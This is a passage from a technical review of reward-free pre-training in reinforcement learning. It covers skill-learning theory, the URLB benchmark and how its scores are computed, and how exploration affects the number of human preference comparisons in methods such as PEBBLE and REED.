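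where the agent chooses ρ\* to keep its total cost as low as possible. The best ρ is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce this average by picking a skill at random, with the learned probabilities, at the start of each episode.

The proof begins with a start ρ and a reward r. Ignoring the environment's constraints, the best ρ\* is proportional to ρ(s) · exp(r(s)). An adversary who wants the agent to end up at some policy's distribution ρ⁺ does the most damage with the reward log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)), which makes the total penalty exactly D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The worst task is therefore the one whose best policy is furthest from the start, so the agent should start where the furthest policy is as close as possible. An older theorem from information theory shows that maximising mutual information finds this point, because pushing the skills outwards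 puts their average in the middle.

In the kitchen example, the furthest policy is 1.17 bits from the average of the skills. If the robot started instead with its time split equally among the kitchen, hall and doorway, staying in the kitchen would be 1.58 bits away.

### What the theorem leaves out

The idealised agent moves directly from one state distribution to another, whereas a real agent can only change the weights of its policy network and must run the new policy to find out how the change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues say that their version assumes a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. It ignores how the agent collects data, estimates its state distribution and updates its network. It also takes the reward function as known, so the theorem's measure of adaptation does not include reward queries. An agent whose initial state distribution is only a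 few bits from the one it needs could therefore still require many reward labels.

The analysis also treats each skill as a separate policy with its own parameters. In practice, one network of limited size has to produce all the skills, and it may be unable to represent some of the achievable distributions.

*Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that this starting point is unrealistic. Most practical methods pick one learned skill and fine-tune it, so the relevant distance is from the task's best policy to the nearest skill. Mutual information does not determine this distance. When several corners lie equally far from the average, a well-spread set of skills can have the same mutual information as a set that includes two near-copies. Yang and colleagues propose an additional score that favours the well-spread set, based on how easily an observer can recognise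 the least recognisable skill.

They also give a procedure that, in theory, finds every corner. It replaces the divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another, and makes each new skill as distant as possible from all mixtures of the earlier ones. Those mixtures don't count as new, so each round adds a missing corner. This solves the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues had left open, but it takes one round per corner. The kitchen and hall need four rounds, but if an environment has around 3 × 10¹⁷ corners, no method could find them all in practice.

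### Which rewards to prepare for

An agent that can learn only a limited number of behaviours has to treat some different rewards alike. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) shows that the best way to do this depends on which rewards one expects. For an agent that must act as soon as the reward arrives, without further training, Ollivier proves that pre-training can directly maximise average return for several broad distributions of rewards.

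Suppose the household robot can keep only one number to summarise the reward function, and the reward on each square is drawn independently from a normal distribution. If the robot can reach any square and has plenty of time, its best strategy is to look at the reward on two squares and go to the better one. Its average reward per step after it arrives would be about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of the 25 squares would give about 1.97 on average. If neighbouring squares are assumed to have similar rewards, the robot should still look at two squares, but different ones.

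The owner in the original example wants the robot on one particular square, and this strategy would find that square only 2 times in 25. An agent that expected such rewards would do much better by giving every square its own number, so that the single number identifies the goal exactly. Which way of pre-training is better depends on what the owner wants.

Ollivier also shows that the skill-learning method VISR comes close to maximising average return when rewards are drawn independently from a bell curve, although it wasn't designed to. This is a second justification for skill learning and, like the first, it depends on a particular assumption about the tasks. Ollivier suggests mixing several kinds of reward during pre-training to avoid overly narrow skills, but leaves open how well this would work. The analysis assumes that the agent knows the new reward exactly. An agent that has only a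 few reward labels, or that will go on to fine-tune its policy, may need different starting skills.

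## How is reward-free pre-training scored, and what did the main benchmark find?

By the theorems in the last section, which kind of pre-training is better depends on what we assume about later tasks, so choosing a kind takes experiments. Researchers score these experiments in several ways, and which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the score used.

### One pair of agents, five scores

Suppose one agent has pre-trained without reward and another has not. Both then learn the same task, with a reward query at every step. The table shows invented returns for each agent, as a percentage of the best possible return.

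| Rewarded steps | Pre-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 25,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 65% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 200,000 | 72% | 95% |

Comparing agents by their return after a fixed budget is simple, because every agent makes the same number of reward queries, but it shows only one point on the learning curve. If a pre-trained agent leads until 100,000 steps and an agent trained from scratch leads afterwards, a test that stops at 50,000 steps will favour pre-training and one that stops at 200,000 will favour starting from scratch. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), fine-tuning ran for up to a billion steps. Agents pre-trained with the skill-learning method DIAYN had a slight early lead over agents trained from scratch on some benchmarks but then lost it, while agents pre-trained with the paper's own method stayed ahead. A shorter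 test could have made the benefits of both methods look lasting.

The number of rewarded steps needed to reach a threshold is the most direct measure of reward-query efficiency. If the curves are straight between the listed points, the pre-trained agent reaches 60% after 25,000 steps and the agent without pre-training after about 80,000. The agent without pre-training reaches 90% after about 180,000 steps, while the pre-trained agent has not reached it by the end. For these agents, the claim that pre-training cuts queries to a third would therefore hold at the 60% threshold but not at 90%.

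The area under the learning curve, divided by the number of steps, is the average return during learning. Over the first 100,000 steps, it is 62% for the pre-trained agent and 39% for the one without pre-training. This measure is sensible for a delivery robot that has to work while it learns. It is less suitable for an owner who will only use the finished policy, because it includes an early lead that has disappeared by the end.

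Researchers can also score the agent with no further training, which here gives 40% against 0%. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) uses this measure, and its method matched or beat earlier ones on 5 of 10 domains. The score isolates what the agent learned before the task, but it may not show how quickly the agent will improve. For example, *EUCLID* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2022) pre-trained a dynamics model with four alternative output layers, called heads. On a walking task, the best head scored 239 points before fine-tuning, and the agent scored 972 after 100,000 rewarded steps. Scoring without further training can still require reward queries, because the agent needs the reward function, or some labels, to find out which of its policies fits the task.

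Coverage is the only one of these measures that uses no reward, so researchers can track it throughout pre-training without making a query. *SEMDICE* (2025) describes a simple version for a simulated car in a valley. The car's state is a position and a speed, which the researchers divided into a 51-by-51 grid. They ran each saved policy for 30,000 steps, counted the visits to each cell, and computed the entropy of the counts. A grid for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds would have far too many cells, so for robots they used nearest-neighbour distances, as APT does.

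RND's results in the mazes showed that the stored data and the final policy need separate coverage scores. The data's coverage matters more if a person will label the stored experience later, while the policy's behaviour matters more for fine-tuning.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a high return. On three simulated robots, the method in *SEMDICE* had the highest entropy or close to it. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the methods that reward surprise or spread, but lower than CIC (contrastive intrinsic control), a skill-learning method from 2022. So coverage can show that an agent has barely left its starting position, but it is less useful for choosing between two agents that both explore well.

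### How the benchmark works

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) scores agents by their return after a fixed budget of fine-tuning, which works for almost any pre-trained agent. Laskin and colleagues chose this measure because they thought the diversity of data was hard to measure in a general way, and that a test without further training would suit only agents built to reach a given goal.

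The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- Walker, a two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run and flip.
- Quadruped, a four-legged body in three dimensions, has to stand, walk, run and jump.
- Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach four different targets.

An agent pre-trains once on each body. The researchers save copies after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million reward-free steps, then fine-tune each copy on each task for 100,000 rewarded steps. They do this with ten random seeds. They run the benchmark once with the body's exact coordinates as input ("from states") and once with camera images. Coordinates already give the agent a nearly ideal representation, so the state version mainly tests the behaviours it has learned, while the image version also tests whether it can learn a representation.

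The benchmark compared eight methods. ICM, RND and Disagreement reward surprise, APT and ProtoRL reward spread, and DIAYN, APS and SMM learn skills. SMM (state marginal matching) also pushes the visited states towards a chosen distribution. Earlier papers had combined such methods with different learning algorithms, and Laskin and colleagues warn that small differences in implementation can change the results more than the pre-training does. They therefore used the same learning algorithm for all eight methods, DDPG when learning from states and the related DrQ-v2 when learning from images. Both algorithms learn a policy and a network that estimates future return, and neither algorithm learns a dynamics model. Two kinds of input, twelve tasks, eight methods, four saved copies and ten seeds make 7,680 fine-tuning runs.

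The benchmark divides each score by that of an agent trained on the task's own reward for 2 million steps, so that tasks with different scales can be averaged. On the Quadruped walking task, the reference score is 866 and an agent pre-trained with Disagreement scored 721, a normalised return of 83%. The benchmark counts as solved when normalised returns are close to 100%, but that only means matching the reference agent, and a better algorithm can exceed it.

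### What it found in 2021

No method solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40–70%. When learning from states, an agent with no pre-training was competitive with most methods. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) lists the reference scores for all twelve tasks. Dividing the published scores by these references gives the following averages for Disagreement, one of the strongest methods, and for an agent trained only on the 100,000 rewarded steps.

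| Body | From states, no pre-training | From states, Disagreement | From images, no pre-training | From images, Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 69% | 72% | 13% | 40% |
| Quadruped | 28% | 75% | 25% | 22% |
| Jaco | 49% | 63% | 15% | 55% |
| Average | 49% | 70% | 18% | 39% |

When agents learn from states, nearly three quarters of the average gain from pre-training comes from Quadruped, and Walker scores rise by almost nothing. When agents learn from images, Walker and Jaco scores rise a lot and Quadruped scores fall slightly. A single benchmark average hides these differences, as does an overall verdict that pre-training "works" or "doesn't work".

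Pre-training with weaker methods could lead to lower scores than no pre-training. On Quadruped from states, agents averaged 23% after 2 million steps of pre-training with ICM, compared with 28% without pre-training. On one of Jaco's reaching tasks, the agent pre-trained with DIAYN scored 11, while the agent without pre-training scored 116.

More pre-training often didn't help. Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods into three families and plotted each family's score against the length of pre-training, for each body and each kind of input. In 9 of these 18 cases, the score stayed flat or fell. They saw this as perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods, because extra reward-free steps were supposed to be the cheap resource. The scores of APS on Jaco, from states, show how large the effect could be. After 100,000 reward-free steps, its average was 81%. After 2 million it was 41%, lower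 than with no pre-training at all. (A later section deals with how fine-tuning can lose or waste what an agent has learned.)

The skill-learning methods did worst as a group. The researchers suspected that these methods' skill inputs were too small. DIAYN had 16 separate skills, SMM's input had 4 numbers, and APS's had 10. A fallen robot can lie on the ground in many distinguishable ways, so a method with few skills can use all of them on different ways of lying there.

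The evidence about which method was best is inconsistent. The paper names APT and ProtoRL as the leaders from states and ICM as the leader from images. But in its own scores, Disagreement is far ahead of APT on Quadruped from states, and Rajeswar and colleagues describe Disagreement as the best performer in the benchmark's tests on images.

### Scores since 2021

Some of these findings were soon out of date. The table shows averages over the same twelve tasks after 100,000 rewarded steps. The figures for DDPG and the 2025 diffusion policy are their published scores divided by the benchmark's reference scores.

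| Input | Method | Reward-free steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | DDPG | none | 49% |
| States | Disagreement (2021) | 2 million | 70% |
| States | CIC (2022) | 2 million | 76% |
| States | TD-MPC (2022) | none | 88% |
| States | EUCLID (2022) | 2 million | 104% |
| States | Diffusion policy (2025) | 2 million | 73% |
| Images | DrQ-v2 | none | 18% |
| Images | DreamerV2 | none | 28% |
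| Images | Disagreement (2021) | 2 million | 39% |
| Images | Plan2Explore | 2 million | 77% |
| Images | Rajeswar and colleagues' method (2022) | 2 million | 94% |

CIC learns skills, so the poor results of skill learning in 2021 did not show that the whole approach fails. The larger change came from agents that learn a dynamics model and use it to plan or to train on imagined experience. A dynamics model stays useful when the reward changes, whereas a policy trained for novelty may have to unlearn much of its behaviour. Yuan and colleagues found that their agent improved with longer pre-training on most tasks. Rajeswar and colleagues extended pre-training to 5 million steps and found that performance improved up to about 4 million, then dropped slightly in only two cases.

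TD-MPC beat every pre-trained agent that lacked a dynamics model, even though it had no pre-training. It learns a dynamics model and plans with it, using only the 100,000 rewarded steps. Yuan and colleagues built their method on TD-MPC, so the two are directly comparable. A better learning algorithm raised the score from DDPG's 49% to TD-MPC's 88%, and pre-training added another 16 points. Pre-training added 23 points each on Quadruped and Jaco, but only 3 on Walker, where TD-MPC had already reached 101% without it.

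When agents learn from images, unlike from states, most of the improvement comes from pre-training. Replacing DrQ-v2 with DreamerV2, which learns a dynamics model, adds only about 10 points when neither agent pre-trains. Pre-training a Dreamer agent with Plan2Explore, a version of Disagreement adapted to such models, raises the average to 77%. These results support pre-training much more strongly than any of those from states, probably because 100,000 steps are too few for an agent to learn both to interpret images and to control its movements.

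Small differences in such tables mean little. Ying and colleagues, whose diffusion policy is the 2025 entry, reran many of the older methods with the benchmark's own code. Disagreement averaged 54% in their runs, compared with 70% in the original results. This 16-point gap is larger than most gaps between rival methods, so a ranking is only trustworthy among agents that the same researchers have run. CIC averaged 74% in their runs, which makes it practically equal to their own method on these twelve tasks.

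Scores also depend on the reference they are divided by. Rajeswar and colleagues divided their method's scores by those of a Dreamer agent trained for 2 million steps. With the benchmark's original references, the average would rise from 94% to 95%, but the Jaco score would rise from 87% to 98%.

The highest averages in the table are still the two from 2022, and it is unclear whether newer work has beaten them. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, report state-of-the-art results on the benchmark for a method that pushes each skill away from the regions that other skills visit. With scores near or above 100%, the original test has little room left to separate good methods. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same bodies for a different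 test. It trains an agent on fixed data sets that four of the older exploration methods had collected, then scores it on new tasks with no fine-tuning.

### Sharing the cost over four tasks

Training an agent from scratch for 2 million steps on each of a body's four tasks takes 8 million rewarded steps. Pre-training once and fine-tuning four times takes 2 million reward-free steps and 400,000 rewarded ones. The table applies this comparison to Quadruped from states, using Disagreement for pre-training and the same invented prices as before ($0.00001 per step and $0.05 per query).

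| Plan for four tasks | Reward-free steps | Rewarded steps | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training from scratch | 0 | 8,000,000 | 100% | $400,080 |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 75% | $20,024 |
| Short training from scratch | 0 | 400,000 | 28% | $20,004 |

Pre-training cuts the number of queries by a factor of 20, but the resulting policies are worse. The agents trained from scratch may have reached 75% long before their 2 millionth step. If they took 500,000 steps, the saving at equal performance would be a factor of 5. The learning curves of the long training runs could show the actual saving, which can't be worked out from the final scores alone.

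Comparing the two cheaper plans avoids that problem, because both use 400,000 queries. On Quadruped, spending an extra 20 dollars on reward-free steps raises the average from 28% to 75%. On Walker, the same spending raises it by only 3 percentage points.

Sharing pre-training across tasks also reduces the total number of environment steps when there are two or more tasks (2.2 million instead of 4 million for two), but the policies being compared are again not equally good.

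### Reward that the protocol doesn't count

URLB describes fine-tuning for 100,000 steps as quick adaptation, which is true for a simulator. But each step is also a reward query, and a person taking two seconds per score would need about 56 hours for a single task. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can learn from fewer rewarded steps than usual, but provides little evidence about whether it could learn from the few hundred judgements a person might be willing to give.

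URLB also ties each new step to a new reward query, although the agent may need only one of the two. In an experiment outside the benchmark's rules, Rajeswar and colleagues let agents learn the task's reward from the data they collected during pre-training. This made no significant difference on Walker and Quadruped, but it helped on Jaco, where the arm gets a reward only near the target. In another experiment, agents that already had such a reward model tried to solve the tasks by planning alone, and most did poorly until they had fine-tuned. As they improved, their dynamics models also changed. So on Walker and Quadruped, the agents seem to have used the fine-tuning steps mostly to learn more about movement, which requires no reward. An agent that queried the reward on a tenth of those steps might do as well, but URLB would not score it higher for using fewer queries.

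The score doesn't count steps taken during the reward-free stage. Laskin and colleagues justify this by assuming that an agent has unlimited access to the environment without reward. That is reasonable for a simulator, but a real robot taking 20 steps a second would need about 28 hours of continuous movement to complete 2 million steps. It would also need repairs and someone to pick it up when it falls.

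Leaving out the queries used for tuning is harder to justify. Laskin and colleagues tried a grid of values for the settings specific to each pre-training method and kept the ones that performed best. If performance means the score on the downstream tasks, each trial uses reward. Trying ten settings on Quadruped, with one run per task, would take 4 million rewarded steps, or 400,000 per setting. That is ten times the number of queries counted above and half the number for long training from scratch. This is easy to overlook in a simulator, but with human judges, the search would use up most of the queries that pre-training was meant to save.

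The agent without pre-training also benefited from tuning. Its settings came from earlier work on DrQ-v2, which its developers had tested on tasks from the same suite. Tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make the comparison between the two agents unfair, but each agent's count of 100,000 queries leaves out the queries used in tuning.

Other choices can consume reward in the same way:

- Picking the best saved copy. The 81% for APS on Jaco belongs to the copy with the least pre-training. Finding that out meant fine-tuning all four copies, which takes 400,000 queries per task instead of 100,000.
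- Picking part of the agent. Yuan and colleagues test each head of their dynamics model on the downstream task and keep the one that scores highest. A version with a single head, which needs no such test, still averaged 100%, so this choice accounts for only about 4 of the method's points.
- Picking what to reuse. Rajeswar and colleagues keep the pre-trained policy for Walker and Quadruped and discard it for Jaco. They give a reason that someone could apply beforehand, the sparse reward, but they also had the benchmark's scores to confirm it.

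An environment's rules can convey information about the reward. Laskin and colleagues point out that in several popular walking environments, the episode ends when the body falls over. As a result, even an agent that never sees a reward learns mostly from experience of staying upright. Skill-learning methods had done well in such environments. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so a fallen robot stays in the episode and the agent has to discover for itself that standing is worthwhile. The researchers think this helps explain why those methods did much worse on URLB.

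One remedy is to tune a method on two bodies, fix its settings, and then report its score on the third. Another is to choose settings using a measure that needs no reward, such as coverage, although this will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. Either way, the published score would be closer to what a user could expect on a task that wasn't used to develop the method.

### What a fair report would state

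A fair report would give both budgets, the number and form of the queries, and the reward used for tuning and selection. It would also show the full learning curve for each task alongside the curve for the best available learner given the same queries but no pre-training. The published results provide most of this information for Disagreement on Quadruped with state inputs.

| Item | Disagreement on Quadruped |
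|---|---|
| Reward-free steps | 2,000,000, shared by four tasks |
| Reward queries per task | 100,000 step scores |
| Reward used for tuning | A grid search, outside the count |
| Average score | 75% |
| Same learner and queries, no pre-training | 28% |
| TD-MPC with the same queries, no pre-training | 75% |
| Queries needed from scratch to reach 75% | Unknown for DDPG, about 100,000 for TD-MPC |

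Pre-training looks indispensable given the 28% but unnecessary given TD-MPC's 75%. Both comparisons are valid, and which one applies depends on whether the algorithm is already fixed. Someone committed to DDPG should pre-train, but anyone free to choose would do better to switch to TD-MPC first, and then consider adding 2 million reward-free steps to go from 75% to the 98% that Yuan and colleagues reached on the same body.

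## Does pre-training reduce the number of human judgements needed?

URLB's fine-tuning stage uses 100,000 step scores per task, far more than a person would want to give. Researchers who train agents from human judgements usually work with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and many let the agent explore without reward before the first comparison. This exploration seems to help, but how many comparisons it saves is much less clear, because the best-known experiment kept the number of comparisons fixed and measured how well the agents performed.

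### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard method comes from the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says that they can't tell. The reward model, a neural network, predicts a reward for every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

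P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 3 and 1, the network gives an 88% probability that the person will pick the first clip. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second, in which case the network changes much more. The researchers also assume that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

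The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing clips of its recent behaviour. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Seven Atari video games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons answered by a program, agents came close to ordinary training or matched it on two of the games, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. In the human tests on Atari, people made 5,500 comparisons, covering about 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps for which each agent trained. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

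Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of queries was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion is reasonable for a task that anyone can judge in three to five seconds. If the judge has to be an expert paid $100 an hour, the same five hours cost $500, and reducing the number of queries would be well worthwhile.

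### What a random agent shows its teacher

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, so about 175 of the 700 showed a robot moving at random. Suppose the household robot also moves at random and never gets beyond the nine squares nearest its dock. The owner's square is six moves away, so neither clip shows the robot reaching it and every comparison is a tie. These ties can rule out the nine squares, but further comparisons of the same squares add no information.

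Two random clips of a simulated body with legs usually differ slightly, but the difference may be too small to judge. Suppose a person's answers follow the formula above and the clips differ in true total reward by 0.1. The person picks the better clip 52.5% of the time, and each answer gives about 0.002 bits of information about which clip is better. If the clips differ by 2, the person is right 88% of the time and each answer gives 0.47 bits, roughly 260 times as much.

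For a task in which the agent balances a pendulum, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to expect many ties when the pendulum had already fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off the screen. "Can't tell" answers are not used to train the reward model, so those queries are wasted.

### How PEBBLE works

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) adds a reward-free stage before the first comparison. In this stage, the agent's intrinsic reward is the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state in its stored experience, similar to APT's reward for spreading out. The stage lasts only 10,000 steps, about ten episodes, whereas URLB allows up to 2 million. By the end, the agent should have more varied behaviour to show.

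PEBBLE then alternates between collecting comparisons and training the policy, rather than making all its queries right after exploring. Making every query early can cause problems. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

The other main change is how the agent uses old experience. The 2017 system used on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can learn from the same stored step many times. But each stored step has a reward predicted by an earlier version of the reward model. If the first version gave a step 0.8 and the current one gives it 0.1, the policy would keep learning from the 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of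 every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This relabelling takes computation but no new human answers, and it also lets the agent use steps from the reward-free stage to learn the task.

### Results and query budgets

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE against Preference PPO, their updated version of the 2017 method. In the main tests, the teacher was a program that compared the clips' true rewards.

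| Tasks | Comparisons for PEBBLE | Result at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, Walker walking, Quadruped walking | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Matched SAC with the true reward |
| Robot arm: closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | Matched SAC with the true reward |
| Robot arm: opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 or 50,000 | Matched SAC with the true reward |

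On the three walking and running tasks, Preference PPO received up to 2,100 comparisons and still didn't match PPO with the true reward. The robot-arm budgets are less impressive, because 50,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

Later groups got weaker results from PEBBLE on Quadruped walking. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a return of about 400 for PEBBLE with 1,000 comparisons, and about 980 for SAC with the true reward. Either the last 400 comparisons make a large difference on this task or the results depend heavily on the implementation.

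### How much of the gain came from pre-training?

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's parts separately on Quadruped walking, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. They reported the results as learning curves with a written description.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Adding relabelling | A significant improvement |
| Adding pre-training as well | Faster learning and a higher final return |
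| Choosing uncertain comparisons instead of random ones | Better on Quadruped, no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah |
| Adding pre-training to Preference PPO | Better on Quadruped and Walker |

Pre-training therefore gave a benefit beyond that of relabelling, and it also helped a different learning algorithm. The learning curves include the 10,000 reward-free steps, so the pre-trained agents had no uncounted practice.

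However, every version in the first two rows used 1,400 comparisons, so the published ablation doesn't show how many comparisons pre-training saves. Measuring that would require training agents without pre-training on several larger budgets to see which one matched PEBBLE. If an agent without pre-training needed 2,000 comparisons, the saving would be 30%. It is also possible that no number of extra comparisons could replace pre-training.

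It is also unclear why pre-training helped. Lee and colleagues think that more varied clips lead to a better reward model. But pre-training also gives the agent a better starting policy and a varied store of experience, which could speed up learning even with the true reward. Only 70 of the 1,400 comparisons on Quadruped come from the first round of questions, which pre-training affects most directly. An experiment could separate the two effects by training the reward model on the pre-trained agent's clips and then starting the policy from scratch.

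The teacher in these tests was a program that compares exact rewards. It can tell two nearly identical clips apart without error, so it can judge random flailing as easily as walking. Any gain PEBBLE made therefore did not come from making the questions easier to answer. Pre-training might help real people more than the experiment suggests, because it could also make the clips easier for them to compare.

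Most later studies have not revisited the question, because they give the same exploration stage to every method they compare. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) does this for fairness, and *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE as the common base for all its methods. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) also keeps the stage, on the grounds that nothing else guides the policy before the first reward model exists. These comparisons can show which addition to PEBBLE works best, but not whether the agents still need the pre-training.

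### Teachers who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with less perfect simulated teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with the probabilities in the formula, so it errs most often on close comparisons. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, with the last ten steps of a 50-step clip getting about 65% of the total. Another teacher may call a tie when the clips are about equally good, and another may skip a comparison when neither clip shows anything worthwhile.

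PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well when teachers could call a tie or skip a question. On Quadruped, these teachers were even more useful than one that always picked a winner. But both methods often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers, even with pre-training. Exploration can produce clips that are easier to tell apart, but it can't correct a wrong answer once the reward model has learned from it.

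### What happened with real people

In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. On most of the Atari games, the program often did about as well as people with 40% fewer answers. The number of answers needed from a perfect teacher may therefore have to be up to doubled when people give the answers. The human results come from a single run per task, and the researchers suspected that some of the difference arose because contractors disagreed with each other or worked at an uneven pace.

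Human answers can also work better than the program's. On a task with a four-legged robot, they led to clearly higher returns, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. This guided the learning better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

Lee and colleagues acted as teachers themselves in a few tests. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50, so 50 comparisons can be enough for a simple behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a backflip, which is 18 times as many. The tests don't show how much of that difference is due to pre-training, because PEBBLE also had a more efficient learning algorithm, the teachers knew the method well, and nobody repeated the backflip without pre-training.

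In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward for Walker got top scores while using only one leg, so the reward itself was flawed. With 200 human comparisons, the agent learned to walk on both legs.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar disagreement among five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. These answers would be errors by a simulated teacher's standard, but they may be what the designer wants to know. The volunteers could see each clip's true return and use it when in doubt, so their answers weren't fully independent of it.

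More recent work suggests that scores can drop only slightly when human teachers replace simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven stored data sets. The average score was 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with human teachers. The whole drop came from two data sets for a walking robot, and the score on one of them fell from 108 to 91. Scores hardly changed on the four robot-arm data sets, where the human teachers had no robotics background.

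### Getting more from each comparison

Several methods extend PEBBLE to reduce the number of comparisons further. SURF uses the reward model to label extra pairs of clips and crops clips to make new variants. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on which several reward models' predictions differ. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) applies reward-free learning to the reward model. In PEBBLE, the reward model learns only from the labelled clips. In the paper's method, REED, the reward model's inner layers also learn to predict the next state from the present state and action, using every step the agent has taken. The comparisons then only have to train a simple final layer on top of these features, although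 they can also adjust the other layers. This resembles the idea behind the linear theorems, where a few features make the reward easy to learn.

The table gives average returns over the whole of training, as a percentage of the returns of an agent given the true reward. The teacher made no errors, and each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED, two versions |
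|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 50 | 21% | 47% | 23% | 38% | 66%, 62% |
| Walker walking | 500 | 74% | 78% | 76% | 77% | 86%, 90% |
| Quadruped walking | 50 | 38% | 48% | 44% | 83% | 65%, 31% |
| Quadruped walking | 500 | 56% | 80% | 110% | 110% | 110%, 110% |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 35% | 55% | 32% | 38% | 63%, 70% |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 86% | 56% | 61% | 80% | 88%, 94% |

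Metcalf and colleagues report that REED performs as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods do with 500. The results in this table only partly support that. On Quadruped, one version of REED with 50 comparisons does better than PEBBLE with 500, but worse than SURF, RUNE and MRN. On Cheetah, both versions do better than SURF and RUNE, but worse than PEBBLE and MRN. On Walker, both do worse than all four methods. The tenfold reduction has better support when the agent learns from camera images, where REED beat PEBBLE on all the walking and running tasks with a tenth of the comparisons.

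The gains were smaller on robot-arm tasks, and the first version of REED failed there completely when it learned from coordinates, because its network came to represent all states identically. To check that predicting next states had produced the gains, the researchers replaced it with a task based on altered images. With 50 comparisons on Walker, the replacement scored 5.6%, against 5.5% for PEBBLE alone.

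Teacher errors removed much of the advantage of the other additions, SURF, MRN and RUNE. Averaged over tasks, budgets and four kinds of teacher, including two that could answer wrongly, they scored 54%, 50% and 46%, compared with 53% for PEBBLE and 68% for the second version of REED.

### Learning policies before the first comparison

PEBBLE's ten episodes of exploration are too few to learn much about how to move. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on pre-training. Its agent learns from stored data that an RND agent collected without reward. It pre-trains a family of policies, each selected by a list of numbers z, then searches for the z that best fits the comparisons. Finally, it fine-tunes its networks on the same comparisons and stored data.

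The table shows average returns with 2,000 comparisons made by a program. The middle column shows results for a version with the same pre-training but an ordinary reward model.

| Body | Best earlier method | Pre-training and reward model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

All these agents had access to the same reward-free data, so the differences come from how they used it. On Cheetah and Walker, most of the improvement appeared even with an ordinary reward model. This suggests that pre-training was the main cause, but the earlier methods also used different learning algorithms, some of which may learn poorly from such data regardless of the teacher's feedback.

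Yang and colleagues also reduced the number of comparisons on Quadruped from 2,000 to 200, which lowered the average return by only about 10%. At three to five seconds per answer, that reduces the human work from about two hours to between 10 and 17 minutes. The method still beat all the earlier ones on Quadruped when 20% of the answers were wrong. The results with human answers were more mixed. On three robot-hand and robot-arm data sets, the method scored 70, 89 and 71, while the best rival on each scored 76, 75 and 70.

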